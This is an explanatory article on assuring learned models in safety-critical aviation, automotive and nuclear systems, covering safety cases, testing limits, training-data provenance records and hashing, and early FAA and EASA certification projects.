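# Assuring AI in safety-critical systems: the origin of data, verified software and restoration after failure

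## What must be assured when a critical system contains a learned model?

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aircraft makers, car makers and industrial plant operators do this before putting a system into service, usually with a regulator checking their work. They have decades of practice assuring software that people wrote line by line.

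Some newer components are learned models, such as neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. Driver assistance systems use them to find other vehicles in camera images, aircraft makers want to use them to spot runways, and nuclear operators are considering using them to predict when a part needs maintenance. Established assurance methods apply only partly to these components. Engineers use three measures to narrow the gap: they limit and record where data comes from (data provenance), check that the software and the model are the approved ones and meet their specification (component verification), and keep what they need to return a failed system to service (restoration).

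### Safety cases and assurance levels

Assurance starts from hazards. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lays out a sequence in which engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, choose safeguards, turn them into written requirements, build the system, check it against the requirements and then monitor it in service.

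The assurance of a critical system is often presented as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the structure of such an argument in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A top claim about the system rests on narrower claims, each of which rests on still narrower claims or directly on evidence, such as a test result or a mathematical analysis. A sceptical reader can follow the argument down through these claims to look for weak steps.

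The top claim concerns the whole system, which matters because many of the worst recent failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved unanticipated interactions between components. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) therefore hold that analysing a learned model in isolation is not enough for an aircraft, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*.

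Not every component deserves the same effort. An assurance level is a grade that sets how much rigour a component needs, according to the harm its failure could cause. Each sector has its own scale:

- Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL) from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety.
- Road vehicles use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D. Here D is the strictest, so the letters run the opposite way from aviation's.
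- Industrial control uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

The industrial scale includes failure rates. According to the table in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, a SIL 4 function that runs continuously may fail dangerously between once in a hundred million and once in a billion hours. Those rates apply to random hardware failures, according to the glossary of itemis, a maker of engineering tools. Software does not wear out. People introduce its faults when they write or change it, so for software the level mainly sets how strict the development process must be.

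### Where the trace from requirement to code breaks

Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning when it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers split this into smaller requirements: read the altitude, read the position of the gear, check both against the warning condition, and trigger the sound. For each one, programmers write code and testers write tests. Records link every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers use the backward links to catch code that does something nobody asked for.

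Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. If the tests never reached some part of the code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, works roughly this way in practice.

Suppose the aircraft also carries a neural network that uses camera images to detect whether a runway lies ahead. The top requirement is still easy to write, but the smaller ones are not, because nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, observes that if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. Instead, they collect example images labelled with the right answers, and these examples become the real specification.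 The National Academies agree and add that such a specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every combination of inputs. The examples can also contain patterns that nobody intended. For instance, researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

Training turns the examples into weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies this as the step where the links to requirements are lost. A large network may use thousands of weights in basic arithmetic, and no engineer can say which requirement a given weight serves.

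Coverage also stops being informative. An input to ordinary code takes only some of the branches, but an input to a neural network exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore produce 100% coverage. Repairs are harder too. A programmer who corrects a faulty comparison can usually tell which behaviour will change, whereas retraining can change the output for any input, including those the model previously got right. Adelard concludes that developers have to repeat all the testing after retraining.

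Some AI systems are non-deterministic by design, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that repeating a test cannot verify such systems. The models now heading for aircraft are not of this kind. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes in its glossary that a network with fixed weights on suitable hardware can give the same output for the same input every time. But a passed test does not show how the model will respond to a slightly different image. Adelard describes the output of many models as a badly behaved function of the input, with odd results between test points.

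In a few cases, a learned model can be checked on every input in a finite list. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked with simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct advice is already listed in a very large table. They trained neural networks to compress the table, ran every entry through them, and stored the correct advice for the entries the networks got wrong in a separate lookup table. In the best designs, the networks alone reproduced at least 97% of the data. With the lookup table supplying the rest, the combined system gives the right advice at every point on the table's grid, though the check does not cover values between those points. The method needs a finite list of inputs with known answers, which nobody has for pictures of runways.

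Conventional processes may be enough for functions where a failure does less harm. Christensen and colleagues cite projects that used them successfully up to level C, including one that classifies runway signs. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing a joint aviation standard for machine learning, also went no higher than level C in a draft. Level A is still a research topic; the runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues analysed at that level was hypothetical.

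### Why more testing does not fill the gap

At the highest safety levels, testing the finished product for longer cannot make up for a design that nobody can read, because the tests would take too long to be practical.

An airliner must have no catastrophic failure condition that anyone would expect to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of its type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a rate of about one failure in a billion hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours of testing is

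$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

With λ at one in a billion and *t* at a billion hours, the chance of no failures is e⁻¹, or about 37%. A system three times worse than the target would still pass the same test about 5% of the time. A billion hours without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the system meets its target, and 95% confidence requires about three billion. On one unit, a billion hours takes about 114,000 years and three billion takes about 342,000. With a thousand units running in parallel, even the shorter test would take more than a century.

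In 1993, NASA's Butler and Finelli made this case about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. Using records from six programs, they estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

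Safety targets for cars are similar. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a target of one death per billion miles is roughly three deaths per hundred million hours. That would be about ten times better than human drivers in the United States. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may insist on a hundred or a thousand times better, which would make the target nearly as strict as aviation's, or stricter.

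Testing works much better when the reliability target is modest or the system rarely has to act. For example, if an emergency shutdown function is allowed to fail once in a thousand demands, about 3,000 trials without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. But the trials must be a random sample of real operating conditions, and the testers need a reliable way to tell right responses from wrong ones, both of which are hard to achieve for a camera-based model.

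Regulators do not rely on testing alone to certify an airliner. Bloomfield and Rushby set out a statistical argument that if inspection of the requirements, design and code has left engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults, a given number of failure-free test hours supports a prediction of about ten times as many failure-free hours in service. They also point out that a maker does not need to justify the full billion hours on the first day. If the first year of service will total 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing can justify it, and that year's failure-free record then helps to justify the next.

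The usual safety argument depends on confidence that engineers gain by inspecting the design. A learned model weakens that argument because there is little in it they can inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that makers should trust such a model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that can override it. They acknowledge that a component that must sense the road to judge the model's output will often need a learned model of its own.

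### Frozen models and their operating conditions

Everything so far assumes that the model in service is the same one that engineers examined. That is true of a frozen model, which does not change in service. Its developer may train a successor on new data, but the successor is a new version and needs its own assurance before installation. Other models keep adjusting themselves in operation. The FAA says developers cannot qualify each version of such a model and have to find a way to assure the learning itself, which it treats as an open research topic. Adelard thinks it is probably infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change is safe.

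Almost all the evidence on safety-critical use therefore concerns frozen models. Freezing also has a practical advantage, because a frozen model is a file that engineers can identify, store, restore and compare with an approved copy. No such copy would exist for the latest version of a model that kept changing.

The world can change even when the model is frozen, so engineers state an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system or model is meant to work. For an automated driving system, this might be motorways, in daylight, in good weather. Claims about safety hold only inside those conditions, so the system has to detect when it has left them. The National Academies warn that this detection can be unreliable. If a car uses a camera and a learned model to detect fog, it will sometimes miss the fog and keep driving outside its domain. A model can also do badly inside its domain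 if its training data included few examples from some part of that domain.

### What each measure is for

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and how it was changed. It is one part of what the European regulator calls learning assurance, the planned actions that show errors in training have been found and corrected. Provenance addresses faults that enter through data, such as wrongly labelled images, gaps in coverage, or examples planted by an attacker. For a learned model, these are faults in the specification, and later tests will miss them if the test data came from the same source. Bad data is also a concern in service, when a false position signal or sensor reading can cause a good model to produce wrong outputs.

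Component verification addresses two other problems: the installed part may not be the approved one, or the approved part may not meet its specification. Engineers cannot assume that the installed model matches the approved one, because they usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller hardware in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues list subtle differences between these two environments among the main obstacles to approval. Regulators disagree about how far a record of careful development can replace evidence about the finished model.

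When a system fails anyway, restoration is the whole process of returning it to service in a verified and approved configuration. It differs from fallback, which is the immediate switch to a simpler controller or a safe condition when a fault is detected. Bloomfield and Rushby use a model that helps distinguish the two. In it, a system can be in one of four states: working properly, containing an internal error, failed safely or failed unsafely. Fallback responds to an internal error by keeping the system running or steering it into a safe failure. Restoration brings a failed system back to working order.

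Fallback and restoration take very different amounts of time. When the perception model in a car fails at speed, a fallback has perhaps a few seconds to slow the car and bring it to a stop, which is too little time to reinstall software. The stopped car still contains whatever made it fail. Someone has to find the cause, choose a version to install, confirm that it is the approved one and decide that the car may drive again, which can take hours or months.

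Restoration also depends on the other two measures. Restoring an earlier model helps only if that model lacks the fault. If both versions were trained on the same corrupted dataset, the engineers will reinstall the fault, and without a record of the data's origin they may be unable to tell.

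## Where may training data come from, and how is its origin recorded?

Developers have to decide which data to accept before they can record its origin. Developers of aircraft and road vehicles first derive data requirements from the operational design domain, because the training examples serve as the model's specification.

### From operating conditions to data requirements

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its approach in a non-binding concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). Engineers draw conventional development as a V that runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing. EASA's learning assurance process is shaped like a W. The first V covers data and training, and the second covers turning the trained model into software that runs on the aircraft.

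The developer lists the parameters of the operational design domain and gives each one a range. For a camera that looks for runways, the aircraft-level parameters might include visibility, time of day and distance. EASA expects further parameters for the model itself, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The model's ranges can be narrower than the aircraft's if, for instance, the model performs well enough only in better weather. Occasionally they are wider, because training on examples from outside the aircraft's limits can improve performance. One range can depend on another. For example, a runway 200 metres away may be visible in fog that would hide it at three kilometres.

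The developer uses these parameters to write data quality requirements, which cover accuracy, resolution, labelling, relevance to the intended use and protection against corruption in storage or transmission. The requirements must also state how engineers can determine the data's origin and trace the data through every later step.

The counterpart for cars is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification that engineers usually call by its number, ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a model that recognises traffic signs for a car on British roads. One safety requirement is that the model must correctly detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. The model must also cope with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.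 Hawkins derives five example requirements for the data:

- The images must be representative of what the car's own camera will see.
- Every sign must be one used on UK roads.
- The box that a labeller draws must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- Each type of sign must have the same number of examples.
- The examples must cover every viable combination of the listed conditions.

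The last requirement is hard to meet. Multiplying the levels gives 1,728 combinations, before engineers remove those that cannot occur. The dataset in the example has 43 types of sign, so one image of each type in each combination would take about 74,000 images, but the dataset contains about 52,000.

### Which sources can a developer accept?

The 52,000 images came from German roads, and Hawkins uses the requirements to decide whether they are suitable training data for a British car. The German camera differs from the car's, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical, so the images can be used. The team removes images of signs that do not apply in the UK, merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class, and discards surplus images of speed-limit signs. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

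However, Germans drive on the right, so many roadside signs will appear on the opposite side of the image from where a British car's camera will record them. The camera check doesn't detect this because it compares only performance and resolution. A source can pass the checks engineers wrote down and still differ from the operating conditions in a way nobody considered.

A developer's own recordings are the easiest to document, since the developer knows the camera, the route and the date. EASA also accepts public data and data bought from suppliers. When data comes from outside, the developer may treat a later point, such as delivery, as its origin, but must explain how the data was managed before then. A developer who pays another company to label images must still set the quality requirements for that work.

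Simulation can supply data for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to record. Developers can also alter real images, for example by rotating or cropping them. Hawkins's team uses simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare, then inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images. EASA prefers developers to test on real data and add synthetic data where needed, such as at the edge of the conditions in which an aircraft can fly. It makes an exception for models built to imitate a detailed simulation, which developers can test entirely on that simulation's output.

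Companies also use large models to label recorded drives, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites one tool that cut manual labelling effort by about a third, with accuracy close to that of human labellers. But the remaining errors are unpredictable, which makes human review slow, so companies also build automated checks to find them. Testing becomes less reliable if the same model labels both the training and the test images, because it may make the same mistake in both, and the test will then mark the trained model correct for repeating it.

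A model can also inherit data from an earlier network. To save time, Hawkins's team starts with a network previously used in an autonomous truck and trains it further on traffic signs. The sign detector's training history therefore includes the truck network's training data, even though none of it is in the sign dataset.

### Coverage, labels and separate test data

EASA groups its data-management objectives under seven numbers, DM-01 to DM-07. They cover collection, labelling, preparation, the split into separate datasets, and verification throughout.

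Preparing data changes it. An engineer might fill a gap in a radar track with an average value, or remove an extreme reading that looks like an error but could be a real example of a rare condition. EASA therefore wants developers to document these operations and make sure the data still meets its quality requirements after each one.

A dataset is complete if it has examples from every part of the operating domain, and representative if the examples follow the right distribution. To check completeness, engineers can divide each parameter's range into intervals and count the examples in each combination of intervals. This works for a few parameters, but ten parameters with five intervals each produce almost ten million combinations. For simple quantities such as altitude, standard statistical tests can compare the distribution in the data with the expected one. Images are harder to assess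 because nobody can list every possible background. EASA acknowledges that developers have to assess completeness case by case, usually relying heavily on expert judgement.

The two aims can conflict with a third aim, balance. Hawkins wants the training data to contain equal numbers of each type of sign so that the model learns the rare ones, but signs are not equally common on real roads. Hawkins therefore does not want the verification data balanced in the same way.

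Under EASA's objectives, developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions during development, and keep the test set for verification. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. For less critical applications, EASA might accept some overlap.

Training and test sets can be too similar even when they share no data points. Consecutive frames of a video are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the next for testing, the model is tested on almost the same image it was trained on. Abbaspour and colleagues also report that in two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the training and test recordings often cover the same places. When researchers separated the sets by location, the measured performance of map-building models dropped significantly.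 In Hawkins's approach, people from outside the development team create the verification data.

So much depends on the test set because theory offers little help for large networks. EASA asks developers to put a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in service. One classic limit is

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

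where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how complex a pattern the type of model can fit, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit fails. If *d* is one million and *n* is ten million, the limit is about 0.55. A model with a 1% error rate in training could then, as far as the formula can tell, have a 56% error rate in service. EASA notes that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. For now, developers can calculate a limit from a large test set instead, which does not depend on the network's complexity. EASA also warns that if developers respond to a poor test result by changing the data and retraining, they may need a new test set.

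EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. It also covers advanced automation that may operate with no human present. According to a blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), developers would have to show that training scenarios and stores of knowledge are correct, complete and representative, as they already do for training data. The post also says the proposal would cautiously allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, in less critical uses. The provenance of these models' training data will often be weak, because the aviation company did not collect the data and may not know what it contained.

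### The dataset lifecycle for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as something engineers specify, build, test and maintain, much like a vehicle part. They write its requirements, design it, and implement it by collecting and labelling the data. Verification checks the dataset against its requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in realistic conditions, since the requirements may be incomplete. Engineers maintain the dataset by updating it as roads, weather or the model's requirements change, partly with data from vehicles in service.

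The data properties specified in ISO/PAS 8800 include completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability, and largely match EASA's. A distinctive part of the lifecycle is a safety analysis of the dataset, in which engineers ask what could be missing or wrong in the data, why, and which safety requirement the model might then violate. For example, if a dataset has no night images, a car might miss a stop sign at night. The engineers then add a requirement for night images and link it to the safety requirement for stop signs.

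EASA's guidance on traceability concentrates on a different link, from each dataset back through every intermediate step to the source data. Engineers need this link to explain where an image came from, and the previous one to explain why it is in the dataset.

EASA is also more specific than ISO about methods. ISO considers vehicle applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements to guarantee low risk, so each project has to build its own safety argument.

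### What a provenance record contains

EASA (2026) advises aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific to ask applicants about their data sources before discussing detailed approval routes. A developer who has kept a provenance record can answer from it. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields such a record needs. The table shows the main fields, with example values for an invented camera frame.

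| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source and collector | Front camera of test car 7, company recording team |
| Date of collection | 14 March 2026 |
| Real or synthetic | Real |
| Technical details | 1920 × 1080 pixels, camera calibration 22 |
| Reason for inclusion | Partly hidden sign in heavy rain; data manager, 20 March |
| Preprocessing | Cropped and brightened with script 3.1; engineer 4, 2 April |
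| Label | "30 mph limit"; annotator 12, 9 April |
| Split | Training set |

The record for a synthetic image must also include the prompt and the random seed, the number that fixes the generator's random choices. Separate fields describe the model, including its starting weights, training settings, source code, software environment and logs.

Developers can record the origin of training data in PROV, a common format from the web standards body W3C. PROV describes things such as images and models, activities such as labelling and training, and the people or programs responsible. Links between these form a graph that engineers can follow in either direction. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) find in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that developers still make little use of provenance. Recording everything takes effort and can slow training, many tools use incompatible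 formats, and the benefits often come much later.

A written record still needs a reliable way to identify each file, because anyone can rename or overwrite one. A cryptographic hash function provides this by calculating a short fingerprint, or hash, from the file's contents. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. An engineer who recalculates a file's hash and gets the recorded value can therefore be confident that the contents have not changed.

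One hash can also cover a whole dataset. Engineers hash every file, then combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, repeating until one value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root. Changing any file changes the root. To prove that an image belongs to a dataset of 52,000 images, an engineer needs only that image and about 16 hashes from the tree.

Cryptographic hashes can detect exact copies but not near-copies. Two consecutive video frames have unrelated hashes, so comparing hashes would not reveal that similar frames are in both the training and the test set. Engineers can look for these overlaps with a perceptual hash, which gives similar values for images that look alike. Abbaspour and colleagues describe researchers who did this with two driving datasets, Cirrus and KITTI.

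### From a camera frame to a released model

Suppose the frame in the table helps to train a sign detector. The company builds the chain of records as follows, with shortened hashes:

1. **Frame.** Test car 7 records the image, and the company's software stores its hash, a91c.
2. **Label.** Annotator 12 draws a box around the sign and selects "30 mph limit". The label file contains the frame's hash and has its own hash, 5be0.
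3. **Dataset version.** Engineers put the frame and its label into version 4 of the dataset, whose Merkle root is 77d2.
4. **Training run.** The record for run 18 contains that root along with the code version, starting weights, settings and random seed.
5. **Released model.** The run produces a model file with the hash c403. Engineers convert it for the car's smaller computer, which creates a new file with the hash 0f6b. They record the conversion and release the second file.

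Someone who finds 0f6b in a car can follow these links back to the frame.

Six months later, an engineer notices that a branch covered part of the sign and that the limit was really 20 mph. The engineer searches for 5be0 and finds the label in versions 4 and 5 of the dataset. Version 5 also contains three copies of the frame with artificial fog added, all with the same wrong label. Run 18 used version 4 to produce model A, and run 21 used version 5 to produce model B. Model C was trained on a different dataset, but it started from model A's weights, so it is affected too. An older model trained on version 3 is unaffected because that version predates the frame.

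The engineer also has to look for the cause. If annotator 12 misunderstood the instructions for partly hidden signs, the company needs to check that annotator's other labels and trace each new error to the datasets and models it affected. If a labelling model produced the label, every label from that version of the model is suspect. If the frame had been in a test set, the error would have distorted the test results of the model being tested, but it would not have changed that model's weights.

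### Tracing single samples through training

This search identifies the models that a bad label could have affected. The record shows that the frame was in the training set, but not when the training process used it or how much it affected the model.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that logs what happens to each example during preparation, training and prediction. FG-Trac puts the logs into a Merkle tree and publishes the tree's root hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter unnoticed. If a developer later edits a log entry, the recalculated root hash no longer matches the published one.

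FG-Trac also estimates influence at checkpoints, saved copies of the model during training. For a training example *j* and another example *i*, it calculates

$$I(j \to i)=\sum_{c}\nabla \ell(\theta_c,i)^{\top}\,\nabla \ell(\theta_c,j)$$

Here θ_c is the set of weights at checkpoint *c*, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Each gradient ∇ℓ shows how changing the weights would change the loss on one example. If the gradients for two examples point the same way, the score is positive, and training on one also improves the answer on the other. If they point in opposite directions, training on one makes the answer on the other worse.

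Chen and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures. They found that one picture of a deer had helped the model with other deer (scores from about 9 to 12) and slightly hindered it on a frog, a cat and a horse (about −1.6). By the same logic, a 20 mph sign with a 30 mph label should hinder the model on other 20 mph signs, but the experiments did not include deliberately faulty labels.

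Tracing had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 76.4% without it and 76.2% with it. Each pass through the training data took less than 2% longer. The logs reached 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes, or roughly 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, the logs for ten million driving images over 100 passes would take up about 200 gigabytes, which a company that stores the images could easily store too.

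The slowdown was greater for a more complex model that diagnosed autism and ADHD from brain scans and personal data. Each pass took about 2.5 times as long on one dataset and 2.9 times as long on the other. Accuracy barely changed, and predictions took about the same time as before. The influence calculation needs the most computation, since its workload grows with the number of examples, checkpoints and weights. A developer with a large driving model would probably run it only for a few suspect images. Chen and colleagues have not tested the system on vehicles or aircraft.

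### What a provenance record proves

A good record lets someone else repeat the work. Vonderhaar and colleagues showed this with a very simple model, a straight line fitted to data. They rebuilt it in a spreadsheet using only the saved data and the recorded preparation steps, and got the same line. A neural network is harder to reproduce because training usually involves random choices, which is one reason to record the random seed and the software environment. EASA asks developers to make each data operation reproducible and to provide evidence that the training process is reproducible.

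But repeating the process also repeats its mistakes. In the invented example, the label was wrong from the day annotator 12 created it. Every link worked and every hash was correct, but the hash showed only that nobody had changed the label since then.

The entries can also be false. If a supplier describes a simulated image as a real one, hashing the description preserves the false statement. Chen and colleagues point out that FG-Trac cannot deal with an operator who deliberately bypasses the logging or suppresses entries before the system publishes the root. They suggest that secure hardware could help.

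For these reasons, EASA treats traceability and accuracy as separate checks. Developers have to look for errors in the source data, bias from using different cameras in development and in service, and mistakes by the people who label and clean the data.

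## How did the first aviation projects account for their training data?

In an early US project, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace brought a small neural network to the FAA and worked out with the agency what evidence would be enough to approve it. In an early European project, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, studied a camera-based landing system to find out what a regulator should ask for.

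### A network that recommends cruising altitudes

The Collins function, Recommended Cruise Level, suggests the best altitude for an aircraft to fly at. Collins used a compact neural network instead of the conventional algorithm, which needs a lot of computation. The network did not give pilots anything new. According to Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*, Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the goal was to test the certification path itself. The network only advises and the pilot always decides, so it was a level D function, the second-lowest on aviation's scale.

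The FAA handles novel questions like this through an issue paper, a document that records how one applicant will show compliance where existing guidance falls short. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what Collins submitted to start the process:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the datasets, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
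- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements, including those for accuracy and reliability

Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year, and they agreed on a method of compliance that covers several of the FAA's technical standard orders (minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment). Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not exempt the network from any of the usual level D requirements.

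The FAA therefore received an account of where the training data came from, but little of it is public. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not identify the source of the data or explain how Collins showed that the examples covered the full range of inputs. The second question was still open at Collins in 2023, when the company's Cofer asked in slides whether developers had enough training and test data, and how they could assess whether a dataset was complete and representative (Cofer, 2023).

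The conventional algorithm is a likely source of the training data. Collins could have run it on any combination of inputs and used its outputs as labels, much as the collision-avoidance researchers trained their networks on an existing table. But this is a guess based on the kind of function involved, and Collins may also have used recorded flights.

The issue paper is also narrower than an approval, since it settles only what evidence the FAA will accept for this network. Neither Ford's remarks nor the paper by Bezzecchi and colleagues mentions an aircraft in service with the network on board.

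### A camera that looks for runways

EASA and Daedalean's first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020. Its example was a system that uses a camera and a neural network to guide an aircraft to a landing. The project's main product was the W-shaped process that EASA later built into its guidance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) summarises this project. The two partners then ran a second project on detecting other aircraft.

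Before training, engineers following that process choose the performance metrics, the network designs they will try and how they will select the best one. They run only the selected network on the test set. Near the end, a separate verification step checks that the team used each dataset correctly throughout and that the data is as complete and representative as required.

Cima and colleagues correct wording in the first report that could suggest the test set is part of the cycle of training and comparison. Developers must keep the test set out of that cycle. They may test several models on it, but only under careful control, because otherwise they can lose the performance guarantee the test was meant to provide.

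A standard statistical bound shows why. If developers test *M* models on the same *n* independent images, then with confidence 1 − *δ* every model satisfies

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{test error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for a single model and 1.9 points if the developers pick the best of 100. The 1.9-point margin holds only if they fixed all 100 models before seeing any results. If they use each test result to design the next model, the formula no longer applies and the real margin can be much larger.

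Independence matters even more for images from a landing camera. Suppose the 10,000 images are video frames from 100 landing approaches, and the network gets either every frame of an approach right or every frame wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent results, and the margin for a single model rises to 12 points. Adding frames is easy, but it helps much less than adding runways, weather conditions and times of day.

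In their summary, Cima and colleagues do not say how many images or approaches the landing project used, how it divided them, or what margin it achieved. The partners published 104 of the full report's 135 pages. EASA later used the landing system as a worked example in its concept paper, but cautions that the paper's worked examples apply the guidance only partially.

The FAA ran its own study of the landing system with Daedalean, aiming to use it in small aircraft as a backup for GPS and other navigation aids. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system identified runways in flight tests whether or not they had appeared in its training data. The results on unfamiliar runways are better evidence, because on a familiar runway a network might do well by recognising nearby buildings, just as the bear detector relied on snow.

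### Why numbers are easier to account for than pictures

A definition in Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, helps to explain the difference between the two projects. Pai, who works at a NASA research centre, defines a model's probability of failure as

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here *x* is a possible input, Pr(*x*) is how often it occurs in service, and **1**_f(*x*) is 1 if the model's answer to it is wrong and 0 if it is right. To calculate the sum, engineers would need a list of the inputs, with the frequency of each and the right answer to it.

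For a numerical function, they can get close. Suppose a cruise-altitude network takes five inputs, such as the aircraft's weight and the outside temperature, and engineers divide the range of each into 20 steps, giving 3.2 million combinations. A conventional algorithm that handles 100 combinations per second would compute the correct output for all of them in about nine hours. Engineers can then check completeness by counting the combinations, and use flight records to estimate roughly how often each one occurs.

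The origin of such data is also easy to record, because it takes little more than the version of the algorithm, its settings and the list of inputs. Anyone who has these can regenerate the dataset and compare it with the original. An error in the algorithm would still carry over into the network, but engineers wrote the algorithm line by line, so they can look for the error with conventional methods.

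Testing a network on a grid of inputs leaves the values between the grid points unchecked. For a small network, engineers can cover these values by calculating with whole ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a neuron might multiply one input by 2 and subtract another. If the first input is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, the result must be between 1 and 4. Repeating this through every layer gives limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the range. Simple ranges tend to become too wide to be useful after a few layers, so practical tools use more refined methods.

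*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) applied such tools to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A second calculation traced every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft's movements stayed within stated limits. It proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical advice could be safe under those limits. With looser limits, the calculation found potentially unsafe encounters, so the proof depends on how well the assumptions describe real flying.

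Network size is one obstacle to doing the same for a camera. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of exact proofs at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than modern image networks have. The other obstacle is that engineers have no definition of a runway in pixels, so they cannot state what they want to prove, and a faster tool would not change that. There are about 10^24,082 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, nearly all of them meaningless noise. For images, engineers therefore have neither the list of inputs nor their frequencies, and Pai notes that they can only put a probable limit on the error rate.

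Developers of camera systems must instead sample real-world conditions, which is slow. Jon Damush, who heads the avionics company uAvionix, told the panel in Evans's report that Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a system that spots air traffic. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation said that developers must prove their training data fully represents the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. He called this hard but manageable with rigour and documentation.

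Pai's main example, an aircraft braking system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi, gives an idea of how much sampling a camera system might need. Pilots also look out for the signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, and the safety assessment allows roughly 2 misses in 10,000 signs. The system must work when the aircraft is 85 metres from the sign and taxiing at 30 knots. The aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves just over a second for detection, in which the network examines 12 images.

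Suppose the system issues a warning if the network finds the sign in at least six of the 12 images. If misses in different images are independent, the network can miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet the target. Testers could support that figure with 95% confidence if the network found the sign in all of 24 independent test images.

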